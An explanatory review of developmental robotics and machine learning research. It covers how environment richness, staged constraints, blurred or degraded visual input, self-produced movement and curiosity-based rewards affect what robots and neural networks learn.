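The gap between seven and four successes in the hidden-resource test could easily be due to chance, even before allowing for ordinary variation between robots. If chance alone had divided the eleven successes between the two robots, a gap at least that large would have occurred about 37 per cent of the time. The differences in the transfer result, ten against none, and in attention to the shrinking ball are far too large for chance of that kind to explain. The two robots therefore did differ, but it remains unclear whether their rooms caused the difference.

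One observation suggests that the rooms, rather than chance, caused the difference between the robots. The standard and rich-room robots behaved almost identically for the first half hour, and they diverged when the rich-room robot began to use its extra objects. If small accidents easily sent robots of this design down different paths, we might expect the two to have diverged sooner.

### What else differed between the environments

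Comparing the boxed robot with the others cannot separate the effect of richness from the effect of moving about, because the box removed both variety and almost any reason or room to move. The boxed robot never had to find a resource or steer around anything, but the tests required both. It could still drive, since it went to the old energy source in all 20 rounds with the AIBOs, but it stopped in eight of ten trials when the cans hid the resource. A robot that had explored a large, bare room for 50 minutes might have kept going.

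The two robots in the open room make a better comparison, since both could move freely. Even there, the robot in the richer room was more active. It kept pushing and circling, while the standard robot was often idle because it had run out of things to investigate. Richness may help a curious robot by prompting it to act. If so, the same objects behind glass would have helped much less. An experimenter could test this by making both robots cover the same distance and touch things equally often, one with fifty different objects and the other with the same few.

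The caregiver also returned in the rich room, while the standard robot never saw the caregiver again after the tenth minute. Part of the rich-room robot's advantage could have come from having company, or from encountering something as large and unpredictable as a person.

The network's design favoured a rich environment, because the program adds nodes when new stimuli arrive. Lones and colleagues report that the robot raised in the rich room grew the largest network and had the most nodes active at once, but this mostly confirms that it met more stimuli. The behavioural tests are better evidence of learning, because nothing in the program guarantees that a robot with more nodes will pick the better charger. A network of fixed size has to fit new things into the same connections as old ones, so it might gain less from variety or even do worse with it. The same group's earlier robots, which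 lacked the growing network, showed none of the developmental stages that Lones and colleagues saw.

### What a replication would need

A replication would raise perhaps 20 robots in each environment, most likely in simulation. It would vary the number of objects, the space to move in and the caregiver's visits separately. It would hide the resource behind something no robot had met, set the curiosity and stress hormones to the same level for every robot in every test, and switch off learning in the tests that do not require it. Repeating the experiment with a network of fixed size would show how much the result depends on the network's growth. The University of Hertfordshire's archive lists five works by Lones, the latest from 2018, and none appears from its title to be a replication.

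Giving robots equal hours of training would not be enough to make their upbringings comparable, because one robot can get much more experience out of an hour than another. The amount of experience matters even when the world never changes. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) describes a simulated robot that had to touch the top of a yellow pillar. It saw the real scene only at the first moment, and then received its own predictions in place of camera images. After 60,000 rounds of training, those predictions were accurate enough for it to complete the task. The researchers contrast them with the same robot's predictions after 30,000 rounds in the same world.

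The choice of test setting also matters. Lones (2016), in *Hormonal modulation of developmental plasticity in an epigenetic robot*, raised three robots of the same design for an hour, each with a different kind of caregiver, then gave each robot ten runs of ten minutes in each of the other two settings. Each robot was better suited to the setting it was raised in than the other two robots were. There was again only one robot per caregiver, but the result is another reason to test in more than one setting.

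### A simulated foetus inside and outside the womb

In a 2016 study done entirely in simulation, Yamada, Kanazawa, Kuniyoshi and colleagues modelled a human foetus at 32 weeks of gestation and changed only its surroundings (summarised in Kanazawa, 2025).

The simulated body had 21 rigid parts, 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors. A model spinal cord drove the muscles and received feedback from them, which kept the body moving without outside instruction. The model cortex had 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion connections, and the team based its long-range wiring on brain scans of 15 infants born early.

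The foetus learned without a reward or a task. In its cortex, if one neuron fired shortly before another, the connection from the first to the second grew stronger, and if it fired shortly after, the connection weakened. The maximum weakening (0.0012) was slightly greater than the maximum strengthening (0.001), so connections between neurons that fired at unrelated times slowly faded. The connections that survived therefore depended on which sensations tended to occur together.

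In one condition the foetus moved inside a simulated womb, with fluid around it and a membrane pressing on it. In the other it lay on a flat, rigid bed. After 1,000 seconds the team froze the connections and fed signals from the head, arms, trunk and legs into the cortex. The cortex that had learned in the womb had more regions that each responded to one particular body part. Among the regions that responded to signals about the body's position and movement, 21 per cent needed input from several body parts at once after learning in the womb, compared with 32 per cent after learning on the bed.

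The difference comes from the sensory signals. In the womb, fluid and membrane press on a whole limb at once, so touch sensors on the same limb tend to fire together, and the learning rule links them. On a bed, a kicking leg changes how hard the bed pushes on the rest of the body, so signals from different body parts rise and fall together, and the cortex learns to mix them.

The team next put both trained brains into newborn bodies lying on a bed and had them move the right arm. The womb-trained brain had more regions that responded only when the sight and the feeling of the arm arrived together. Learning about its body in the womb seems to have helped it connect vision with touch.

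This comparison is stronger than the one with the Koala robots because the team ran each condition five times with consistent results, and nothing in the learning rule favoured the womb. But the muscles responded to feedback, so the surroundings may have changed how the foetus moved as well as what it felt. The team also measured only responses in the cortex, and never tested whether the foetus could do anything better, such as reach for its own foot. Kanazawa adds that shortening a simulated gestation is not the same as a premature birth.

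The simulated brain learned more about its body in the womb than in the bed, even though the womb is the poorer environment by the usual measure, with no toys, no other people and little to look at. It learned more because the sensations in the womb were better organised for learning about the body, and adding objects to the bed would not obviously have helped.

### Exposure and use

More recent comparisons, mostly with simulated learners, have begun to separate what a learner encounters from what it does with it. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took their idea from a study in which residents of Padua, which has maze-like streets, generally navigated better than residents of Salt Lake City, which has a regular grid. Because cities differ in many ways besides their streets, Liu and Borisyuk built a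 small maze in which they could change one thing.

The maze had a pink wall that was sometimes missing, which opened a shortcut to the goal. Each agent trained with its own fixed probability that the shortcut would be open. All the agents had the same network and the same reward for reaching the goal, and each trained for six million steps after it began to reach the goal reliably. At 36 points along the way, Liu and Borisyuk froze a copy of each agent and tested it from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed.

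When the shortcut was closed, every group soon took the best route. When it was open, the agents that had seen it open more often in training learned to use it sooner. Agents that had found it open in at least 30 per cent of training episodes ended up taking it nearly every time, while those that had found it open in 10 per cent took it about half the time. The environment therefore clearly improved the skill it let the agents practise, but it did not make them better navigators in general.

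Liu and Borisyuk also looked for nodes in the networks that responded to the pink wall. Early in training, these responses were stronger in agents that saw the wall more often. By the end, the agents that had learned to use the wall to plan a route had the strongest responses, regardless of how often they had seen it. This fits the suspicion that the Koala in the rich room gained more from pushing its cans than from seeing them.

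An environment can also determine whether learning helps at all. *More complex environments may be required to discover benefits of lifetime learning* (2024) describes robots whose bodies evolved over many generations. Depending on the run, each new body got anywhere from a single try at moving to 50 tries to improve its control. The researchers compared runs at the same total of 100,000 tries, so more tries per body meant fewer bodies. On hilly ground, the runs with a single try did better at first, but by the end those with 30 or 50 were significantly ahead. The researchers suggest that simpler surroundings may hide the benefit of learning. A bare room could likewise make a good learner look no better than a poor one.

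Some kinds of extra information are also easier for a learner to act on than others. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) reports on agents trained by reward on long tasks, in environments enriched with either guidance about what to do or fuller descriptions of what was there. Guidance generally helped more. The researchers attribute this to agents having to work out what to do with a fuller description, which takes longer than following directions. The fuller descriptions became more useful late in training, once the agents had mastered the basics.

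## Does the order in which experience arrives matter?

An experimenter can control the order of a machine's experience by changing either the world or the learner. Changing the world means presenting easy scenes before hard ones, for example by leaving toys in plain view for a month before hiding any. Changing the learner means restricting what it can sense or move, perhaps by blurring its camera or locking its elbow, and lifting the restriction later.

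Starting with simple scenes or a restricted body could make learning faster. Fewer things change at once in a simple scene, so the learner can more easily work out what caused what, and a restricted body leaves fewer movements to try. But a learner raised on easy scenes may pick up rules that hold only there, such as that objects never disappear behind one another. A restriction also withholds information and uses up time the learner could have spent practising with its full abilities.

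*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the learner's body and surroundings both change in stages. The learner starts as a foetus that cannot see. After birth it is near-sighted for three months, and its muscles slowly become strong enough for crawling and then walking. A simulated mother shows it objects early on, and it handles more of them itself as it develops. The simulation stops at 12 months, partly because nobody could program a mother to respond sensibly to everything an older child might do.

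Pothula and colleagues call SEDRo ongoing work and offer it as a tool for other researchers. To study staging with it, an experimenter would have to switch off one kind of staging at a time, such as by giving one baby sharp eyesight from birth while keeping the mother's schedule unchanged. López and colleagues' simulated infant would allow a similar comparison, because the experimenter sets its age at the start. One infant could grow up through a series of bodies while another had a two-year-old's body throughout.

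### An iCub that gained its joints in sequence

In *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics* (2014), Law, Shaw and colleagues at Aberystwyth University took an iCub, a child-like humanoid robot, from random movement to picking things up. They used constraint lifting, in which they locked most of the robot's joints and released each group once the robot had reached a set level of skill with the previous one.

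The robot had no task. Its program gave every new sensation a high "excitation" value, which faded with time and repetition, and the robot attended to whatever had the highest value. When nothing was new, it moved more or less at random, which roboticists call motor babbling. If a movement seemed to produce a new sensation, the robot repeated it, and if the sensation came back, the program stored a link between the two. The robot learned in this way, for example, which eye movement brings a spot at the edge of the camera image to the centre.

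The robot could move its eyes from the start. The program unlocked the neck once eye control was good enough, and unlocked the arms and waist once the robot could direct its gaze with its eyes and head together. The program never ran arm and waist learning at the same time, because the robot could not have identified which one caused a change. Infants gain control in roughly this order, from the head down.

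A rough calculation shows why this might help. The experiment used 15 joints: three for the eyes, two for the neck, two for the waist and four for each arm. If each joint had only ten positions, the whole body would have $10^{15}$ postures. Learning the groups separately leaves

$$10^3 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 2 \times 10^4 = 21{,}200$$

The saving depends on learning each group separately, but the neck can't be learned entirely separately from the eyes because it carries them. The robot therefore used what it had learned about its eyes when it learned about its neck.

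| Minutes from the start | What the robot began to do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Move its eyes towards things |
| 20 | Turn eyes and head together |
| 60 | Reach for things it saw |
| 120 | Bend at the waist to reach |
| 140 | Touch objects repeatedly |
| 160 | Point at objects out of reach |
| 170 | Play with objects |
| 210 | Stack one object on another |
| 230 | (End of experiment) |

The robot could reach to within a centimetre of a target, accurately enough to grasp objects six to eight centimetres across. It learned the earliest arm movements in a simulator, where it could not damage itself, over a separate 90-minute timeline. A companion paper, *From Saccades to Grasping* (Law, Shaw and colleagues, 2014), reports that it took under three hours to progress as far as skilled reaching.

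Law and colleagues attribute this speed to the stages. They made comparisons within parts of the sequence, but they do not report running the whole sequence with every joint free from the start, which they considered impracticable.

### What happened when the constraints changed

The researchers ran seven one-hour sessions, releasing the robot's neck at a different time in each, ten minutes apart. The robot learned the most about its neck when they released it 10 to 20 minutes into the session. When the neck was free from the beginning, the robot could not learn to use it until its eye control had partly developed, and it learned more slowly overall. When they released the neck late, little of the hour remained for learning to use it.

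An order therefore appeared even when nobody imposed one. Shaw and Lee draw the same conclusion from this work in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, and suggest that robots may not need explicit constraints to develop in stages. The sessions show that the time of release affects how fast a robot learns, but they all stopped after an hour, and a robot with a poorly timed release might have caught up in a second hour.

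The best time to free the neck also depended on the surroundings. When the robot had only one fixed target straight ahead, it could not move its eyes far without losing sight of it, and eye learning stalled after covering about half of the visual field. Freeing the neck let the target appear in new places, and coverage rose to about 80 per cent. Locking the neck therefore held back eye learning in a poor environment, although it had helped in a more varied one.

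Law and colleagues compared ways of learning to reach in the simulator. In one, the robot spent its first ten minutes in a modelled womb, where it could not see, and stored the arm positions at which its hand touched the wall. Later it returned to those positions, looked at its hand, and made small movements to learn where each one took the hand. Other learners did the same without the stored positions, or learned only from their attempts to reach. They then tested each approach on 24 targets and compared the distance the hand travelled with the straight-line distance.

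| What the robot had learned from | Hand's path, as a percentage of the direct path |
|---|---|
| Womb positions and watching its hand | 107.5 |
| Watching its hand only | 149.5 |
| Neither | 179.5 |

The womb positions helped because they lay near the limits of the robot's reach. After ten minutes of watching its hand, the robot with those positions had practised an average of 8.4 movements at each of 36 places, or about 300 in all. Without them, it had practised an average of 15.9 movements at each of 22 places, or about 350 in all. The better learner had therefore practised slightly less, but in more places. An engineer could have achieved much the same effect by typing in a list of well-spread positions. The result is good evidence for varied practice, but weaker evidence that touch has to come before sight.

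A simulated robot also stored far fewer rules about what its actions do when it learned in stages (227) than when it learned without them (19,244). This saves a lot of memory and search, but the count doesn't measure how well the robot could reach in either case.

### Three stages that build on each other

The robot arm in *Staged Development of Robot Skills* (Ugur, Nagai and colleagues, 2015) started with more abilities built in. It could detect objects, reach for them and make a swiping movement, and its hand closed by reflex when something touched the palm.

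In the first stage, the robot swiped at an object 64 times, varying where its hand made contact and sometimes opening its fingers at random. A program then sorted the swipes by the pattern of contact with the palm and fingers into four groups, which the researchers could recognise as pushing, grasping, releasing and missing. Sorting the same swipes by how the object had moved, or by whether it stayed in view, did not produce such clear groups.

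In the second stage, the robot tried its new actions on objects of various shapes and sizes. It learned to predict whether an object could be grasped or pushed and where the object would end up. With enough training objects, its position predictions were off by less than five centimetres on average.

In the third stage, the robot copied people. It split each demonstration at the pauses and looked for an action that would produce each step. Three tutors who did not know the robot worked this way tried to teach it to carry one object around another. They needed 14, 20 and 18 attempts, and gradually began to use motionese, slowing down and pausing between steps.

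Ugur and colleagues did not compare this robot with one that learned without stages. They froze each skill before starting the next, they say, to keep the system simple to build and analyse. Some of the order was also unavoidable, because a robot cannot learn what grasping does to a cup before it can grasp. The meaningful comparison would therefore be with a robot that kept improving all three skills at once.

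Freezing makes early experience permanent. Ugur and colleagues note that if the hand had moved much faster during the first swipes, it would have knocked objects away before the fingers could close. The robot would then never have discovered grasping or releasing, and would have had only pushes to work with in the later stages.

### Blurred pictures before sharp ones

Image-recognition networks allow cleaner experiments, because researchers can train many of them on the same photographs and change only the order. Researchers usually simulate stages of development in such a network by degrading its input as an infant's eyes do. The stages belong to the learner, since the photographs themselves stay the same.

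Blur removes fine texture but preserves outlines, so a network that starts with blurred pictures has to combine information from large parts of the image. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues summarise a 2018 face recognition experiment, led by one of them, that tested this idea. Networks that went from blurred to sharp images developed units that responded to coarser patterns over larger areas. They also recognised faces at different levels of blur better than networks trained on several other schedules. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (2023), Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr also varied how quickly the blur lifted, and they too report a benefit from early blur.

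Perhaps, though, a network only needs to see blurred images at some point in training. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) point out in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* that adults see plenty of blur too, since anything out of focus or at the edge of vision is blurred. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained networks on images with five levels of blur, from none to strong, in random order. According to Vogelsang and colleagues, this kind of training also makes networks more robust to altered images and more reliant on overall shape. They mention another study in which reliance on shape rose modestly whether the blurred images came first or were mixed with sharp ones.

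### A visual diet from birth to age 25

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested order more directly. They collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to 25 years and used them to degrade photographs according to a simulated age $t$, in months. As $t$ rose, the images became sharper. They also gained colour, according to

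$$I_t = (1 - S_t)\, I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\, I_{\text{colour}}$$

where $S_t$, the sensitivity to colour, goes from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The treatment of contrast is less familiar. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, wide ones for broad areas of light and dark and narrow ones for fine detail. Lu and colleagues deleted every pattern weaker than a threshold

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\, 1)}$$

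where $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the image's strongest pattern and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a newborn misses, and $\lambda$ affects how quickly the threshold falls. Blur removes narrow patterns however strong they are, whereas this threshold removes faint patterns of any width.

To find out what the networks had come to rely on, the researchers used pictures with conflicting clues, such as an aeroplane with the texture of elephant skin. The shape bias is

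$$B = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two numbers count answers that match the shape and answers that match the texture. Adults score about 0.96, and image networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4.

The researchers trained networks on 1.5 million labelled photographs, letting different aspects of vision mature:

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
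|---|---|
| Nothing (full-quality images throughout) | 0.34 |
| Sharpness | 0.41 |
| Sharpness and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Sharpness, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Blur, the focus of most earlier work, made little difference compared with contrast. Each row represents only one network, but the gap between 0.41 and 0.73 is probably too large to be luck, and the full diet also raised the shape bias in eight other network designs.

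A longer simulated infancy generally had a stronger effect, but could reduce accuracy. The version that aged one month with each pass through the photographs reached a shape bias of 0.90. The version that aged four months per pass, and also had different contrast settings, reached 0.70. This four-month version named 65 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the network with no diet. A version that aged at an intermediate rate lost about four points.

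The shape bias measure excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture, so a network could score well while recognising very little. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether networks could recognise shapes hidden in scenes, such as a cat formed by the layout of a village. The network with the longest infancy recognised 36 per cent of them, compared with 9 per cent for the ordinary network.

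Lu and colleagues tested the effect of order by giving some networks the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in random order instead of by age. After the first 20 simulated months, these shuffled networks relied on shape less than those trained in the natural order. The gap was consistent across three networks of each kind, but the paper shows it as curves, without a figure for its size. The natural-order networks also finished on nearly perfect images, while the shuffled ones kept getting degraded images to the end. That difference probably doesn't explain the result, since late degraded images should have made the shuffled networks rely more on shape.

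### Why an early habit can survive later training

A toy example shows how early blur could permanently affect a network that never loses its ability to learn. Suppose a network should output 1 for any picture of a cat, based on two clues, the outline and the fur. Their weights, $a$ and $b$, both start at zero. A sharp picture shows both clues, so the output is $a + b$ and the squared error is $(1 - a - b)^2$. A blurred picture shows only the outline, so the squared error is $(1 - a)^2$.

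If all the pictures are sharp, the two weights rise together and stop at 0.5 each. If blurred pictures come first, $a$ rises to 1 while $b$ stays at zero. Sharp pictures then produce no error, so the weights don't change, however many follow. The network keeps relying on the outline because using the fur would not improve its answers.

Now suppose the blurred pictures come between two long runs of sharp pictures. Both weights are 0.5 when the blurred pictures begin. The blurred pictures raise $a$ to 1, which raises the output for a sharp picture to 1.5. The second run of sharp pictures then lowers both weights by 0.25, to 0.75 and 0.25. The same blur has half the effect on the difference between the weights, only because it came later.

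When blurred and sharp pictures are mixed, only $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ fit both kinds, so a network that trains for long enough ends up with the same weights as the one with early blur. This may be why random blur also makes real networks rely more on shape. It also suggests that the gap between the natural and shuffled orders might shrink with longer training, though real networks have millions of weights and may not behave so simply.

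Later training erases the early habit when some of the new pictures contradict it. If they show cats under blankets, with only a patch of fur visible, an outline weight of 1 no longer helps and $b$ has to rise. In Lu and colleagues' networks, the preference for shape appeared by a simulated age of 20 months and stayed fairly stable up to 25 years, apparently because ordinary photographs seldom contradicted it.

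### Critical periods in children and machines

A critical period is a time when missing some experience does harm that later experience cannot repair. Shaw and Lee note that children and animals who lack important stimulation at certain ages can have delayed or reduced abilities. Children born with impaired sight, for instance, tend to reach a lower final acuity the longer they wait for treatment. Shaw and Lee propose using robots to study this, since nobody could deliberately vary a child's early senses.

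Some children born with cataracts have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of an image fit together, even after surgery. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the children missed part of the normal slow development of sight. But the children also went without clear images for months, which could have caused the damage by itself. Longer waits make both problems worse, so the link between delay and outcome does not show which is responsible. Ordinary networks skipped the blurry stage without a period of blindness, and they relied on texture. This makes Lu and colleagues' explanation plausible, but it does not show that a child's brain works the same way.

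A test for a critical period in machines would apply the same restriction early in some learners and late in others, then give them all the same long recovery with normal input. The iCub sessions had no recovery period of equal length, and the shuffled visual diet spread the degraded images throughout training.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on videos of objects or on recordings from a camera on a child's head. For the first 30 per cent of training, the images went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp. The remaining 70 per cent was normal input, using the standard method's images. These networks recognised objects and judged depth better than networks given the standard training throughout.

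However, the staged networks also had to represent neighbouring video frames in similar ways, a rule that stayed in place until the end of training. This rule uses order over short periods, since two views seen moments apart probably show the same object. The standard networks did not have the rule, so the staged networks' overall advantage could have come from it as well as from the early blur.

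Head-camera recordings also have a natural order, because what a baby sees changes as it learns to sit, crawl and walk. Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on such videos in 2023. Lu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the order affects the visual features a network learns, and suggest combining age-ordered videos with their own changes in image quality, so that both the scenes and the learner's vision would change with age.

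Any such experiment also has to allow for how fast the network learns at different times. Cai and colleagues used a common schedule that makes each change to the weights smaller as training goes on. Ignoring a short warm-up, the size of a step after a fraction $p$ of training is

$$\eta(p) = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\,\big(1 + \cos \pi p\big)$$

At 30 per cent of the way through training, steps are still 79 per cent of their largest size, but at 90 per cent they have shrunk to about 2 per cent. Under this schedule, early images would affect the network more than late ones even if nothing about infant vision were special. An experimenter could check by restoring the large steps after the recovery period and continuing with normal images. If the effect of the early blur then faded, it had lasted because of the schedule.

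## Does the learner have to act for itself?

When a network learns from a child's head camera, the child controls where the camera points and the network only receives the pictures. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put kittens in a similar situation to find out whether an animal can learn to use its eyes without choosing its own movements.

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day when they put them in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and a mechanism carried the other along an equivalent path, so both saw much the same things. They then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020), in *Rediscovering Richard Held*, report that the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, while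 those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement is crucial for developing visual skills.

The test recorded what the kittens did, though, not what they saw. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, note that both kittens may have seen the drop equally well. The kitten that rode may have had no chance to learn how to move its legs in response.

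A follow-up experiment tested whether riding had made the kittens generally reluctant to respond to what they saw. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used for walking and failed with the other. General reluctance would have made it fail with both eyes. But the kittens might also have learned less while riding because they paid less attention, and this experiment could not rule that out.

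Another team tested attention directly. Some kittens sat in a stationary cart and watched toy cars race around a track, while others could set their cart moving by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk about, but both passed the cliff test. Kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing to hold their attention failed it. Walking is therefore not necessary for this skill. Froese and Ortiz-Garin add that all the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so nobody has shown that a completely still animal would learn.

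Being carried may also do harm of its own. Kittens that had first ridden and only later walked needed more hours to learn a simple response to an approaching surface than kittens that had always walked. Perhaps riding had taught them that their own efforts don't affect what they see. A recent experiment with mice is hard to interpret for the same reason. Each mouse walked on a large ball in front of a screen, but only one mouse in each pair controlled the two displays. The visual cortex of the other mouse developed less well. Its lack of control could explain this, but so could the irregular relation between its movements and its view.

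Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to remove this problem with 35 pairs of people. Each person in a pair held a device that vibrated according to its distance from an object, and both devices were attached to the same bar. One person slid the bar while the other let a hand move with it, and both judged which of two objects was wider. They found no evidence that control improved perception itself. However, the participants were adults with a lifetime of practice at judging widths, and several said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space.

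Control matters more when the skill involves movement. In one of Held's experiments, people wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they rode in a wheelchair, whether someone pushed them or they controlled it themselves. Choosing where to go was therefore not enough, and they apparently needed practice with their legs. Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's results, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. His experiments are therefore better evidence that movement helps than that it is necessary.

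### Two ways to reward curiosity

A robot that moves freely needs some reason to do one thing rather than another, and its designers may not want to set it a task. They can reward it for prediction error, so that it seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict. In raw camera images, however, much of the error comes from details such as flickering shadows. Many systems therefore predict a shorter description of the image:

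$$r_t^{\text{error}} = \lVert \hat{\phi}_{t+1} - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next image, $\phi$ turns it into a list of features, and $\hat{\phi}_{t+1}$ is the robot's prediction of that list. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which uses learned features of this kind. A common way to learn the features is to train a network to infer, from two successive images, which action the robot took between them. This training does little to make the network represent anything that the robot's actions do not affect.

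This helps with shadows, but not with noise that the robot can switch on. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses the example of a television showing white noise. If the robot can turn the television on, its own action causes the noise, but practice will never make the dots predictable.

Designers can instead reward learning progress, which is how much the robot's predictions have improved. One method keeps an older copy of the robot's predictor and gives both copies the same new observation:

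$$r_t^{\text{progress}} = e_{\text{old}}(x_{t+1}) - e_{\text{new}}(x_{t+1})$$

where $e$ is the prediction error of each copy. Suppose a robot can either push a toy car or watch the television, and the older copy dates from its previous visit to the same thing. These numbers are invented:

| Visit | Error, car | Progress, car | Error, television | Progress, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 10 | – |
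| 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A robot rewarded for error earns 10 points every time it watches the television and never more than 8 from the car, so it ends up watching the television permanently. *Curiosity-Critic* reports that an agent with this reward does no better in such surroundings than one that acts at random. A robot rewarded for progress gets nothing from the television, because both copies of its predictor can only guess an average grey, so their errors are equal. It plays with the car instead, and leaves once it has little more to learn from it.

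Rewarding progress also has drawbacks. Something too hard for the robot at the moment produces no progress, so the robot cannot distinguish it from noise and may give up on it too early. Progress is also harder to measure in practice than in this table, since a predictor's errors rise and fall for many reasons. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes a new version of the progress reward, still calls robust exploration in the presence of noise an open problem.

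### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner tried the progress reward on a real robot at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris (*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, 2007). They put an AIBO, a robot dog, on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. They gave it no task or timetable. It first spent time on things that were easy to learn, then moved to harder ones, and avoided situations where it could learn nothing.

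This order follows from the reward. Suppose looking around at first earns the robot three points of progress per minute and batting a toy earns two. The robot looks around until its progress there falls below two, then starts batting. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, describes the result as a developmental sequence that nobody constructed by hand. In the iCub experiments at Aberystwyth, by contrast, a program controlled when each group of joints was unlocked.

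The objects on the mat still limited what the robot could learn. A curious robot chooses its own order, but only from what its surroundings offer, and with one toy it would soon run out of choices. An orderly sequence also doesn't show that the order helped the robot learn. An experimenter could test this by recording everything the curious robot experienced and training an identical robot on the same episodes in shuffled order.

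### The Okinawa robots and their 180 commands

Theodore Tinker, Kenji Doya and Jun Tani at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) measured how much curiosity speeds up learning. In their study, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (*Science Advances*, July 2026), a robot learned to touch the top of a yellow pillar, guided only by its own predictions.

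The robot is simulated and looks like a small truck crane, with two wheels and an arm that has two joints. It has 16 touch sensors, senses the position of its arm, and has a camera that records colour and distance at 16 by 16 pixels. In each trial, two objects appear at random places in an arena and the robot receives a three-part command, such as "push left red cone". The vocabulary has six verbs, six colours and five shapes, which makes 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them, and the researchers tested them on the other 120.

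A robot had 30 steps to carry out the command, and earned a reward if it succeeded. A second voice named any goal it achieved, even if it was the wrong one. A robot that had pushed the blue pole by mistake therefore still found out what people call that. The researchers added two rewards of the robot's own:

$$\text{reward}_t = r_t + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z_t)\,\|\,p(z_t)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

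The term $r_t$ is the reward for obeying. The last term, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, is larger when the robot's choice of movement is more random, which keeps it from settling too early on a few habits. The middle term is curiosity. The robot's network keeps an internal summary of its situation, $z_t$, with $p$ as its estimate of that summary before it senses the result of its movement and $q$ as its estimate afterwards. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the estimate moved. If both are bell curves with the same width $\sigma$ and with centres $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, then

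$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

With a width of 1, a shift of 2 earns two points and no shift earns nothing. This gives the robot some protection from the television, because once its summary amounts to "a screen full of noise", new dots need not change it. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) cites the Okinawa team's 2024 finding that this kind of curiosity withstands noise better than a reward for raw prediction error.

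During training, the part of the network that chooses movements learns to increase the curiosity term, while the part that predicts sensations learns to reduce it. A movement that produces surprises soon becomes predictable, so the robot has to find another.

The researchers raised ten robots at each level of curiosity. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands they had never trained on, compared with 41 per cent for the robots without curiosity. After another 60,000 rounds, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed, but robots could learn nearly as much without it.

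Robots that were curious only about sight, touch and the position of their arm did worse than those that were also curious about the second voice. The most curious robots earned extra reward for achieving things whose names they did not expect to hear. This probably drew them towards the link between words and actions that the test measured, so part of the gain depends on a tutor who names everything correctly.

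Midway through training, the curious robots often ignored their commands and knocked things over. OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes this behaviour as play-like and quotes Tinker's view that it helped the robots learn faster. The comparison between curiosity levels supports that view, but it does not isolate the effect of knocking things over. Tani cautions in the same article that the robots do not think like children.

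### Why more words helped, and why exceptions got worse first

The researchers also tried a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, which gives 48 possible commands, and again trained the robots on a third of them. These robots did about as well as the others on the commands they had practised, but their success rate on new commands was only 29 per cent. A word such as "red" appears in only about four of their 16 practised commands, compared with about ten of 60 for the larger vocabulary. When a network trains on "red" in more combinations, it gains less from memorising whole commands and more from learning what "red" contributes.

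This is one of the clearest benefits of richness in a simulated robot, because the amount of training was the same. But the small-vocabulary test was harder, because pushing left and pushing right, the slowest actions to learn, made up half of its verbs and only a third of those in the large vocabulary. That may explain some of the gap, although the small-vocabulary robots could carry out those actions when they had practised the command.

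In a third experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. To earn the reward for "watch magenta pillar", a robot had to go near the green pole, and vice versa. Nine of the ten robots did well on these exceptions early on, then got worse, then improved beyond their earlier level. None of the ten robots trained without the swap showed this U-shaped pattern. Children show a similar pattern with irregular verbs. They say "went" at first, later say "goed", and then return to "went".

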